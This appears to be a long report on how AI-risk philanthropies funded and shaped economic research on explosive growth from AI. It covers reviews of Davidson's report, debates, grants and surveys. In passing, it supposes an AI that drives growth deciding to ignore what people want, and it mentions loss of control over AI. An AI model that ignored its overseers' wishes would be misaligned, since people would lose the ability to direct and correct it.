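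The next objection was about adjustment costs. Firms would have to keep scrapping equipment and building something better to double productivity every two and a half years. Moving from the horse to the airplane required airports, supply chains and new skills, and a thousandfold gain would presumably require even more. Davidson suggested two ways to avoid this problem.

One way Davidson suggested growth could reach 30 percent a year was by bringing everyone up to the living standard of today's rich. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average is about $10,000. Closing that gap within 18 years would mean growth of 30 percent a year, and Davidson thought it would not take much new infrastructure. Jones pointed out that this differed from the report's argument because it was about poorer people catching up, while the report's models describe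 the most advanced economies.

The claim about infrastructure is also hard to believe. People with $1 million a year spend it on large houses, travel and other people's time. Supplying those to eight billion people would require an enormous amount of construction.

Davidson's other, stronger suggestion is that AI systems could become experts in law, medicine, programming and teaching by studying what is already online, and companies could then run as many copies as they liked. The AI systems could also talk a plumber or a factory worker through a job in real time. Where the law requires a human professional, the AI could do most of the work and the professional could sign off on it.

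Jones replied that prices would fall as fast as quantities rose, so these services would soon make up very little of the economy. The two then calculated how much output would rise if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well. Jones got a 50 percent increase and Davidson a fourfold one. An economy growing 30 percent a year would reach Jones's figure in about a year and a half and Davidson's in a little over five years. Even on Davidson's numbers, AI would have to move on to other tasks quickly for explosive growth to last a decade. Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth as long as AI was limited to such services, and he suggested that AI might then turn to medical research or robotics.

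Jones expected political resistance from pilots, doctors, lawyers and the owners of old equipment, who would try to block whatever made their skills or equipment worthless. He also doubted that governments would dismiss workers in powerful public unions. Davidson agreed that this "could delay things significantly", but he did not think it would stop explosive growth permanently, because one permissive region could go ahead and others would follow or fall behind.

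Jones's last point was that most people live in countries that don't fully use the technology the world already has. Economists usually explain this by weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson accepted that the research on AI and growth did not address them. But he thought part of the explanation was a shortage of skills, which AI could fill. As evidence, he noted that skilled foreigners who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries.

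This evidence is weak because many such people work for foreign companies or aid organizations that bring their own management, equipment and customers. Hammond's evidence on migrants to the United States also supports Jones.

In his replies, Davidson conceded something on nearly every point but mentioned no change to the report. Jones had reviewed the final version, so the exchange mainly recorded the disagreement.

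### Would people want that much growth?

Vollrath gave the most negative answer. When Open Philanthropy asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in all tasks, he put the chance at about zero for GWP and perhaps 20 percent for productivity. This is a more direct challenge than doubting that such AI will exist, because Vollrath didn't expect the AI to have the effect Davidson predicted.

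Part of the difference between Vollrath's two numbers comes from leisure. People in rich countries work fewer hours than their grandparents did. If wages doubled every seven years, a person who started work at 21 could retire by 35, or work only every other year. Productivity could then rise rapidly while output stayed flat.

Leisure could cancel out explosive growth only for a while. To offset productivity growth of 30 percent a year, people would have to cut labor and capital by 23 percent a year, which would shrink a 40-hour week to about three hours within a decade. Davidson argued that robots could keep producing while people worked less. Vollrath agreed that output might eventually depend only on machines and technology, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

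Vollrath also expected Baumol's cost disease to hold back explosive growth. When refrigerators become cheap, people don't buy a dozen of them, but spend the money on services such as vacations, surgery or classes. He added that people sometimes don't want an improvement. He didn't want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient, and he predicted that more and more things would sell because someone had made them slowly by hand.

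Davidson gave three answers. Average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people still wanted ordinary goods. Countries competing for military power might spend more on weapons as weapons improved. And people might build huge numbers of robots to do medical research, since nearly everyone wants a longer and healthier life.

Vollrath conceded a good deal. He granted that catching up could keep demand from limiting growth for a long time, possibly a century, though growth of 30 percent a year would shorten that. He also agreed that the desire for health might have no limit. He was still sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but he was open to a maximum of 100 or 1,000 times today's level. A thousandfold rise would allow 26 years of growth at 30 percent, which is hard to reconcile with his probability of zero, but he never withdrew that number.

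Vollrath also objected that the report seemed to him to assume growth would keep accelerating unless someone found a reason why not. He thought the burden of proof should fall on those predicting acceleration, because economists have theories that explain steady growth, while the extrapolation had no theory behind it. He illustrated the problem with his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 had she continued at that rate. Davidson replied that he had meant to compare two trends without treating either as the default, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer.

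Gaggl was much more favorable. The copy of his review is unsigned, but Davidson links to it under Gaggl's name. He spent about seven hours on the report and its background, and he found Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable". His doubts were about how long explosive growth could last.

Gaggl estimated the most that anyone could consume in a year at roughly $4 billion, the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew in a year. Starting from an average income of about $23,000, everyone would reach that level in about 46 years at 30 percent annual growth, or in more than 600 years at 2 percent. He asked what the point of more research would be once everyone had as much as they could use. Davidson suggested that better technology could keep raising living standards without using more resources. Gaggl agreed this was possible, but thought people might then want variety or happiness that GWP would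 not measure.

An increase in Gates's wealth is a poor measure of what he consumes. Vollrath made a similar point about Jeff Bezos, who invests most of his income. But the conclusion changes little if the limit is far lower. If it were $40 million a year instead of $4 billion, the world would reach it after 28 years of explosive growth, which is more than enough for a funder that wants to know whether AI will transform society.

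Gaggl also raised a subject that Davidson's question left out, which was how to steer innovation toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. He and Korinek were among the economists thinking about this. They worried that extreme inequality could lead to unrest or even coups. But Gaggl saw that explosive growth would weaken the case for steering. If full automation could make everyone as rich as Gates within a few decades, it might be better to let it happen and share out the proceeds in the meantime. Davidson still thought steering might be a good idea on balance.

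Gaggl's calculation assumes that people would share the proceeds and stay in charge. He questioned the second assumption, asking when an AI that drives growth through its own ideas might think of ignoring what people want.

### Korinek's question about GWP

Korinek called the draft inspiring and agreed that economists should take accelerating growth seriously. He objected mainly to the use of GWP, which counts what people consume and what they invest in order to consume later. A server farm counts as an investment, but most of the electricity and maintenance an AI system uses would count only as a cost of producing something else.

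He described two islands. People live on one and sell oil to the AIs on the other, where technology doubles every year. The AIs sell services to the people. These services are amazing, but they make up a small part of what the people buy, and the price of energy keeps rising because the AIs want so much of it. Human GDP grows modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year.

The arithmetic is the same as in the bottleneck models. If AI services make up 3 percent of what people buy and double every year, they add about 3 percentage points to human GDP growth. A rise in energy prices could cancel that out. Korinek thought one of the most likely outcomes was that AI would take off while human GDP stagnated, and he thought living standards could even fall.

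This matters more to a funder worried about losing control of AI than the exact probability of 30 percent growth does. On Korinek's second island, AI systems hold most of the world's productive power, yet GWP, the statistic Open Philanthropy had chosen to detect transformative AI, would barely move. Davidson told Jones that he wanted to say more about human and AI GDP in future, but he kept GWP as the measure in the report.

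Korinek also warned against trusting laws inferred from economic history without understanding their causes. Extrapolating the growth in animals' size up to the dinosaurs would have predicted creatures tall enough to touch the moon. He thought a break in the structure of the economy best explained the Industrial Revolution, and he put significant weight on the possibility that none of the historical patterns would hold in the future. If machines had been getting steadily better at replacing labor over the past two centuries, that trend might help predict a takeoff, but he saw no clear sign of it in the data.

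### What the reviews changed

Korinek's review had the most visible effect, probably because he read a draft. Davidson marked three changes on the review. He rewrote the argument to cover all accumulable inputs instead of only labor and capital, which improved the theory. He also explained more clearly where growth comes from in different models. Finally, he acknowledged that every growth model might be missing something important, which weakened the claims he based on the theory.

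Davidson cites a survey of economists that Nordhaus helped conduct. Every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Davidson gave three reasons not to rely on the survey too heavily. The respondents rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, they weren't asked about outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely, and they saw growth data only for the twentieth century. He thought they might have answered differently if they had seen the longer record and an explanation of how AI could speed up growth.

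Jones and Vollrath read the whole case, discussed it with Davidson and still considered explosive growth very unlikely. They are just two people, and Gaggl disagreed with them, but their answers make it less likely that the surveyed economists were skeptical only because they had not heard the argument.

The criticism seems to have done little to lower confidence at the funder. Later in 2021, Karnofsky acknowledged that many of the reviewers disagreed strongly with this and related reports. He wrote that after examining the details he believed "more strongly than before" that this could be the most important century in history.

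In 2022 the Future Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. One critic asked why experts should bother to enter when the reviews by Jones and Vollrath had apparently changed so little. Davidson answered that the reviews had been useful because they reassured him that he wasn't missing a big consideration, and that he now understood why some experts still disagreed.

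Reading reviews mainly to find out what is missing is sensible, but it makes things hard for critics whose main point is that known considerations deserve more weight. Jones and Vollrath mostly raised considerations that Davidson already knew about, but they thought he should take them much more seriously. A reader looking for omissions can learn from such critics and still leave the estimate unchanged.

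### The debate in Asterisk

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, was a skeptic on the funder's own staff. He joined in November 2022 to lead its grants on innovation policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*. In June 2023 he debated Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch, in the magazine Asterisk.

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu assumed AI that can do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. This settled the question of duration that had complicated the exchange with Jones. Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, mostly near the low end of what counts as explosive.

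Clancy mainly argued that progress depends on many different tasks and that people have been automating some of them for a century without speeding up growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI too. Many jobs leave no written record for a machine to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and car dealers, planning offices and licensing boards have rules. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, mostly cancels out, so more intelligence on both sides adds little.

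Besiroglu replied that AI differs from earlier machines because one system could take over many tasks at once, and because companies can buy more computing power much faster than a country can train engineers. He thought researchers could avoid many delays by running experiments in parallel. For example, a company could launch dozens of different rockets at the same time instead of waiting a year between designs. He argued that the rewards for removing regulatory obstacles would be immense. He added that AI could weaken democracy by making it easier to suppress protests, which would give those who profit from AI more say over the rules.

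Clancy answered that no single bottleneck had to be decisive, because their effects add up. He also thought the replies built one speculation on another. The political argument, for example, depends on AI already being very powerful, which was the point in dispute. This is a fair criticism of Besiroglu's case, though Clancy's list of bottlenecks was speculative too. He suspected he was failing to imagine many other bottlenecks.

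His deeper objection was that economic models cannot make reliable numerical forecasts so far outside past experience. He trusted them to predict faster growth, but not how much faster. Besiroglu ended by suggesting that any estimate from 25 to 75 percent would be reasonable, though neither changed his own.

For a funder, the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Besiroglu put the chance of AI this capable arriving during the century at about 80 percent. Combined with that figure, his estimate implies about a 52 percent chance of explosive growth, and Clancy's implies 8 to 16 percent. Davidson's published lower bound was 10 percent. A funder willing to act on a 10 percent chance could therefore accept everything Clancy said about growth and keep its priorities.

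Asterisk's editors presumably chose the speakers, but Open Philanthropy employed Clancy, was a major funder of Epoch, and had paid $730,000 to launch the magazine. Open Philanthropy (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) record further grants to the magazine of $937,231 and $1,134,769, bringing the total to about $2.8 million. Asterisk says it has full editorial independence.

Despite the money, Clancy explained his doubts again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes a podcast. In March 2025 he took over the funder's new Abundance and Growth Fund. But his grants were for innovation policy, so his presence on the staff did not mean that a skeptic was choosing which economics of AI to fund. The debate also included no labor or institutional economist. Both speakers argued from the same family of growth models but disagreed about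 how far to trust them.

Epoch AI later tried to answer such objections by building them into a model. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes three additions, one of which assumes that workers displaced by AI never move to other tasks. With all three included, the model still produced explosive growth around the point of full automation, and growth of 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

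This is more than most modelers do to address their critics, and it shows that the result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. But the additions are part of the same model, so they don't address Clancy's complaint that such models may be unreliable in a world so different from the past. The 12 percent growth rate also depends on fast automation, since the slower automation that Jones and Tonetti measured after 1950 never brought growth close to 12 percent.

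### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held its own essay competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. Anyone could enter, whereas the funder had usually chosen its critics in advance. A panel of its own employees judged the entries, looking for essays that informed their thinking. Open Philanthropy also set the two questions, one on how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2043 and the other on how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe. Neither question was about growth, wages or institutions.

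An economic argument won one of the two first prizes all the same. Basil Halperin, then a doctoral student in economics, and his co-authors Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish asked whether financial markets expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up interest rates. In the standard formula,

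real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth in consumption) + yearly risk of death

Suppose impatience adds 1 percentage point, the aversion term equals 1 and there is no added risk of death. The interest rate is then 3 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 31 percent when it grows by 30 percent. Long-term interest rates were far too low to suggest that investors expected explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. Either both were unlikely in that period, or markets were badly wrong and people who knew better could make a lot of money.

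The essay used a kind of evidence that Davidson's reviewers had not, since interest rates depend on what investors expect rather than on past growth. Interest rates are good evidence of what investors believed in 2023, but weaker evidence about AI. Few government bond traders had thought much about explosive growth, and betting against a whole market for decades is expensive even if the bet turns out to be right.

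The judges found the essay useful, but its win doesn't show that anyone at the funder changed a probability or a grant because of it. Halperin did join the discussion, though, and is one of Davidson's co-authors on the 2026 model in which progress in several research fields combines to produce explosive growth.

### The Unjournal's paid evaluations

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports and ratings alongside any response from the authors. Its managers, not the funder or the authors, organize the evaluations. But some of its money comes from AI risk philanthropy. *Just Ask the Model*, a study carried out with The Unjournal, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long Term Future Fund and EA Funds as its funders, and the first two also support AI safety.

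The first paper in The Unjournal's series was *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones explain how bottlenecks can keep growth steady. RePEc, a database of economics papers, lists evaluations by Seth Benzell and Philip Trammell and a response from Aghion, Jones and Jones. The evaluations came too late to change the paper, which had been in print since 2019.

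The Unjournal also commissioned evaluations of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, and of Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. A few people end up judging one another's work, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had both reviewed Davidson's report. Trammell then evaluated a paper by two other people who had commented on the report, and Benzell evaluated both that paper and Trammell's own.

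Publishing the evaluations helps outsiders check what those few people said, but it does less to bring in economists with other interests. None of the dozens of papers that RePEc lists for The Unjournal from 2023 to 2025 is about AI's effect on wages or employment, and the list includes neither Acemoglu's productivity estimate nor Nordhaus's tests.

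## What was funded, and why growth models were favored

The Unjournal can only evaluate research that somebody has already paid for. Funders of AI risk work influenced the economics of AI earlier, when they chose which projects to support. Public records show much of what they funded but rarely what they turned down or why, so explanations for the lean toward growth models rest mostly on indirect evidence.

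### The main economic works

The table covers work by the funders' own staff, by groups they supported, and by Forethought, which has other donors but works on the same questions.

| Work | Date | Who paid | Kind of economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model of growth since 10,000 BCE | 2020 | Open Philanthropy, his employer | Growth with increasing returns |
| Trammell and Korinek's literature review | 2020, revised 2023 | An Oxford institute funded by Open Philanthropy employed Trammell | Review of growth models |
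| Davidson's report on explosive growth | 2021 | Open Philanthropy, his employer | Mainly semi-endogenous growth |
| Davidson's model of AI takeoff | 2023 | Open Philanthropy, his employer | Growth model in which AI takes over tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's review | 2023 | Open Philanthropy supported the project | Growth models with and without new ideas |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 2025 | Epoch AI, whose largest disclosed donor is Coefficient Giving | Growth model in which AI takes over tasks |
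| Forethought's papers on the intelligence explosion | 2025 onward | Private donors | Idea production in software and chips |
| Karger and colleagues' survey | 2026 | Open Philanthropy grant | Forecasts of growth, jobs and inequality |

"Takeoff" means the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human work to AI that can do nearly all of it. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both try to forecast this transition instead of assuming it has already happened. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on chips. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Epoch AI describes GATE as complex, with more than forty parameters. Users can test many assumptions, but it is hard to see which ones produce a given result.

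Institutions have a small place in this work. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu suggest giving some weight to theories in which institutions are a more fundamental cause of growth than ideas, and so being somewhat less confident that a larger workforce would bring explosive growth. They spend one paragraph on this and still consider the argument from ideas strong "in the absence of more specific critiques". They take regulation more seriously, but as something that could slow growth rather than as one of its causes.

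### Grants to outside researchers

Open Philanthropy also paid outside economists and forecasters. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* and *Epoch AI*, which reproduce Open Philanthropy's own records, give the figures for two of the grants below. One grant came from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and is recorded in its *University of Virginia* (2025).

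| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Neil Thompson (2020) | How better algorithms affect growth, and what AI systems cost | $550,688 | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT, Neil Thompson (2022) | Trends and impacts of AI and computing | $13,277,348 | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT, Neil Thompson (2023) | Trends and impacts of AI and computing | $2,911,324 | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI (2025) | General support | $4,132,488 | Open Philanthropy |
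| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel on AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects | $1,071,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University | Workshop on the economic and social effects of transformative AI | $120,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Virginia, Anton Korinek (2025) | Economics of transformative AI | $109,564 | Future of Life Institute |
| World Economic Forum | Workshop on AI policy and prosperity | Up to $50,000 | Open Philanthropy, as listed by Good Ventures |
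| Future of Humanity Institute (2021) | Survey asking economists how likely much faster growth is | $30,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The table lists only a selection of the funding. Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 grants by Coefficient Giving, and a general grant to a university or think tank can pay for economics without mention of it in the record. The salaries of Roodman and Davidson do not appear as grants. The table therefore can't show what share of the money went to growth theory.

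None of the grants in the table went to Acemoglu, Autor or Nordhaus. This is weak evidence of how the funder regarded them, since well-known professors have other sources of money and may never have applied. Two recipients have ties to labor economics. Korinek studies wages as well as growth, and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose Stanford lab helped organize the workshop, later led the payroll study of young workers.

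The three MIT grants, about $16.7 million in total, fit the supposed pattern least well. Thompson's lab studies what computing costs and where using it is economically worthwhile, which is closer to applied economics than to growth theory. In a 2024 forum thread, *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, a critic who had read most of the lab's research questioned whether the funding was a good use of money. The critic considered a paper on the cost of computer vision systems irrelevant to existential risk.

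Thompson also co-authored the computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, which gave Acemoglu the 23 percent figure that did much to keep his productivity estimate low. The grant records don't show whether Open Philanthropy paid for the study, but the funder was clearly willing to support a lab whose results could make AI look less important in the near term.

### Funded work on jobs and inequality

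Open Philanthropy also sought the kind of evidence that labor economists produce. In a call for proposals, *studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems built from LLMs*, its staff asked what large language models could do in practice and suggested randomized trials that give some workers access to AI and compare their output with that of a control group. As examples, they cited a trial in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in half the time, and one in which consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but did some worse.

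Other suggestions included representative polls on how people use AI, interviews with companies that had adopted it, and data on AI revenues and interest rates. The call closed in May 2024 after paying out $2 million. Ajeya Cotra drafted most of the call, with help from Davidson and another colleague, so people who had worked on AI timelines and explosive growth were now asking for workplace experiments.

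Unlike labor economists, they were asking in order to find out what AI systems would soon be able to do, because the right approach to safety depended on it. A trial that measured how much faster people worked with AI would have suited them, but a study of whether those people were then paid more would have told them little about AI's abilities.

The survey by Karger and colleagues is much closer to labor economics. They asked about employment, wealth inequality and policy as well as growth, and they discuss Acemoglu's estimate alongside the models of explosive growth. They surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, drawn from those who study AI, those who study technological change and prominent economists in general, including Nobel laureates.

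The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all work in homes and factories. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050 if that happens.

| | Recent level | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | About 2 to 2.5 percent a year | 3.5 percent a year |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6 percent | 55 percent |
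| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | Not given | 80 percent |

Open Philanthropy paid for a survey in which leading economists, asked to imagine very capable AI, mostly rejected explosive growth. They attributed about half of the fall in labor force participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. Their typical 80 percent range for growth was 1 to 7 percent, and even 7 percent is less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold. Some of them pointed out that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

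The 2026 survey is the strongest evidence in the grant records against the idea that the funder avoided skeptics or questions about work, but it is recent. In 2021, the funder spent $30,000 on a survey of economists that asked only about growth. Two of the 2026 survey's authors, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, were growth modelers already well known to the funders.

### A different question brought in different economics

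Growth theory may have been favored because the funder had asked about growth. Davidson explained in 2021 that the case for working on AI's risks would be stronger if AI's effect on society were larger or came sooner. A study of wages after industrial robots arrived would not have helped estimate the size or timing of that effect.

If this explanation is right, the funder should have welcomed other kinds of evidence on the same question. It did so when it gave a first prize to an essay about interest rates and when it paid for expert forecasts. The explanation also implies that a team with a different question would choose different economics, as one did in 2026.

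That June, Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing staff offered $10 to 30 million for work on how transformative AI could affect health and incomes, especially among the global poor. Their *Request for Proposals* asks who is helped, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. It describes a world in which AI drives explosive growth and ending poverty becomes technically possible, though the poor are not guaranteed a share.

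They also describe a world in which call centers and software outsourcing disappear, and with them one of the main ways in which poor countries have grown richer. A large young workforce then becomes a burden, because governments collect less tax from wages just as more people need help. To prepare for this, the staff suggest projects that a labor or development economist would recognize:

- a map of which occupations are exposed to AI in poorer countries, for less than $100,000
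- a quarterly survey of pay, hours and employment in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation, for $100,000 to $1 million
- research on tax systems that could survive a fall in wage income, for $100,000 to $1 million
- a team inside a government to redesign cash transfers for workers who lose their jobs, for more than $1 million

The call shows that Coefficient Giving does not dismiss labor economics, and its staff see no conflict between worrying about jobs and taking explosive growth seriously. But the call is small by the funder's standards, since even $30 million would be about 7.5 percent of its estimated AI safety grants in 2025. Academic economists may find it a poor fit, because the staff prefer new organizations and practical projects, and are "very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact".

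The comparison with 2021 is imperfect. By 2026 AI was much more capable and its effect on jobs was a public issue, so the staff who work on AI risk might have changed their interests too. But the division of labor within Coefficient Giving has stayed the same. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) directs work on extinction and similar threats to a separate AI fund. The question a team there has to answer seems to determine much of the economics it funds.

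### Growth models can use a forecast of AI's abilities

Growth models also had a practical advantage. A modeler can represent AI that replaces workers by counting machines as labor, so a forecast of AI's abilities can go directly into the equations.

That made it easy to connect economics to the rest of Open Philanthropy's work. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation the human brain performs, Cotra used this and other evidence to forecast when AI would match human abilities, and Davidson drew on that forecast to estimate what would then happen to growth.

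Suppose, for example, that AI researchers forecast that machines will do half of all tasks in 2030 and 90 percent in 2035. In the bottleneck model with an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, output would reach 4 times its original level in 2030 and 100 times in 2035. That is a 25-fold rise in five years, or growth of about 90 percent a year. This result depends almost entirely on the AI forecast and the generous assumption that the economy can build all the machines it needs in time.

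A labor economist who compares payrolls in occupations more and less exposed to AI has no equivalent place to insert a forecast for 2035. This helps explain why the funders preferred growth models to studies of past data, but not why they preferred them to all of labor economics. Acemoglu and Restrepo's models also divide work into tasks and let machines take them over, and Korinek and Suh used the same approach to calculate what would happen to wages. A funder could have put Cotra's forecast into such a model in 2021 and asked about wages instead of output.

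### An argument from inside Epoch

Some of the sharpest criticism of the focus on research came from Epoch AI, one of the groups the funder supported. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would raise output mainly by doing ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett began with research's past contribution to growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. By official estimates, privately funded research accounted for 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett added a similar amount for public research, which brought research's share to about a fifth of productivity growth. About half came from workers having more and better equipment, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

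They then compared research with labor in general. A 1 percent increase in labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Even if research explained all growth in TFP, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, its effect would be half that of labor. Under that assumption, doubling research would eventually raise output by 23 percent, and doubling labor would raise it by 52 percent.

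Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would take over research first. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that just six required only abstract reasoning. Many of the others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or running complicated studies. By the time AI could do all of this, they argued, it would already be able to do most ordinary jobs.

Their figures do not show where the first AI workers would be most useful. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in research. If general labor is only five times as important for output, a dollar's worth of extra labor adds roughly four times as much to output in research as elsewhere. Research could therefore be the better use of AI workers while they are scarce. Companies might still put them into ordinary jobs, because competitors capture much of the benefit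 of a discovery. Once AI workers are plentiful, ordinary jobs offer the larger total gain.

The list of tasks is also a better guide to medicine than to AI research, which takes place mostly on computers. Erdil and Barnett argued separately that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. They calculated that if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7, a common figure for labor and capital in manufacturing, software progress without more chips would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

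On this point Erdil and Barnett disagreed with Davidson and Forethought, who give research a much larger role. But unlike Acemoglu, they still expected growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times its present rate, once machines had replaced most workers, and they used the same theory of increasing returns to explain why. Erdil later left Epoch with Tamay Besiroglu to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the two consider an intelligence explosion implausible but are convinced that the economy will come to double every year or two.

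Erdil and Barnett predict that waves of job losses will come before explosive growth, and that public opinion about AI will have changed profoundly by then. If they are right, risk funders have a stronger reason to study labor markets, and would be mistaken to plan for politics to stay as they are until shortly before transformative AI arrives.

### A filter for catastrophe

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its examples of catastrophe were deliberate misuse of AI systems and loss of control over them.

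They listed six subjects: technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Strategic analysis included takeoff speeds and timelines, which Davidson's 2023 model and GATE are designed to study. A growth modeler could therefore apply without changing research topics, while an economist who wanted to study the wages of young office workers would have had to explain how the results could help prevent a catastrophe.

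Such an explanation is possible, since mass unemployment could cause unrest and weaken workers' power to resist a government, but an applicant would have to make that case first. Coefficient Giving said familiarity with the perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it also said it expected many strong applicants to hold views very different from its staff's. Someone can know the funder's outlook and reject it, as Acemoglu presumably would, but economists who have never come across it are at a disadvantage.

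The call is better evidence of a general attitude than of why growth models were favored. It came years after Open Philanthropy's main reports on growth, which its own employees wrote without having to apply for funding. It was also about governance, so the absence of labor economics from the list is weaker evidence than it would be in a call about economics. The 2024 call for workplace trials shows that the AI staff could be flexible about methods when they thought the results would help them understand AI.

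In principle, the filter probably affected institutional economists less than labor economists, because institutional economists study how groups gain and keep power, which is closer to the funder's concerns. But neither of the call's two examples of catastrophe involves a small group using AI to take control of a country, so an economist who studies coups or captured governments would have had to fit the proposal under "misuse".

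### Whether labor economists already had money

Coefficient Giving looks for neglected problems, meaning those where useful work would not happen, or would happen more slowly, without its support. Labor economists who study AI do have other funders:

- The Sloan Foundation's *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025) records a grant of $1,635,867 for a large team that studies how AI adoption changes jobs and skills.
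- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports scientific research, is paying for studies of job training and of AI's effect on the productivity and pay of disabled delivery workers.
- Equitable Growth, an American research organization, is helping to pay for three more rounds of a national survey on the use of AI at work.
- Anthropic has a research fund whose first priority is AI's effect on workers.

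By contrast, few foundations in 2020 would have paid someone to study whether the world economy could grow by 30 percent a year, so a funder looking for neglected questions had good reason to choose that one.

The most direct evidence that staff think this way about labor markets is in the June 2026 call. They expected work on poorer countries to be more neglected than work on rich ones, and gave that as a reason to emphasize poorer countries. The judgment looks sound, since most of the grants just listed concern American workers.

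It is harder, though, to test whether neglectedness explains the choices made in 2020 and 2021. These other grants are mostly recent, and they support research on AI that already exists. They don't show whether other foundations would have paid for a study of wages after full automation, and in 2021 that subject may have been as neglected as explosive growth. The sums are also modest. Sloan's grant is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to Thompson's lab.

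### A small circle and a shortage of labor models

The same people appear repeatedly in this work. Trammell and Halperin both had a part in the 2026 survey. Trammell also reviewed Davidson's report before joining Epoch, and Halperin wrote a paper with Davidson. Besiroglu belonged to both Epoch and Thompson's group at MIT when he and Erdil wrote their review. They thanked Davidson, Korinek and Thompson for comments. Roodman, who built Open Philanthropy's first long-run growth model, was writing for Epoch AI by September 2026.

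Training could make the pattern last. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a two-week course in which Trammell gave most of the lectures and Zach Mazlish, one of Halperin's co-authors on the prize essay, gave some of the others. The first week covered AI in standard growth models, first in production and then in research. The second covered other growth models, inequality and the long-term survival of humanity. Students who learn the subject in this order will probably think of it as a branch of growth theory.

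Close ties do not prove favoritism, because very few economists worked on human-level AI before about 2023 and those who did were bound to meet. The links also extend beyond growth theory. Halperin and Trammell assisted with a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The agenda takes its definition of transformative AI from Karnofsky but also covers wages, inequality, safety nets and the concentration of power. Their work on it brought the concept of transformative AI from AI risk philanthropy into mainstream economics and connected it to questions that the funders had mostly left aside.

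Showing that networks caused the preference for growth models would require evidence about economists outside the circle who sought funding and were refused. A less deliberate process is more plausible, because people who need a reviewer, a co-author or a lecturer ask someone they know, and the people in this circle mostly knew growth theorists.

The funders also had few labor models of human-level AI to choose from. Growth theorists had started much earlier. Robin Hanson published a model in 2001 in which annual growth jumps from 4.3 percent to roughly 40 percent once machine intelligence is widely used. Labor economists mostly studied technologies that firms had already adopted. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that most economists who study AI's effects do not consider AI that improves itself.

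The change is recent, and organizers still had to ask for it in 2025. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a conference that September at which the three asked economists to "suspend disbelief" and assume AI that performs at or beyond the level of the best human minds. An earlier volume from the same series, published in 2019, was mostly about AI that did one kind of task. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, not the AI risk funders, support the research program behind the conference.

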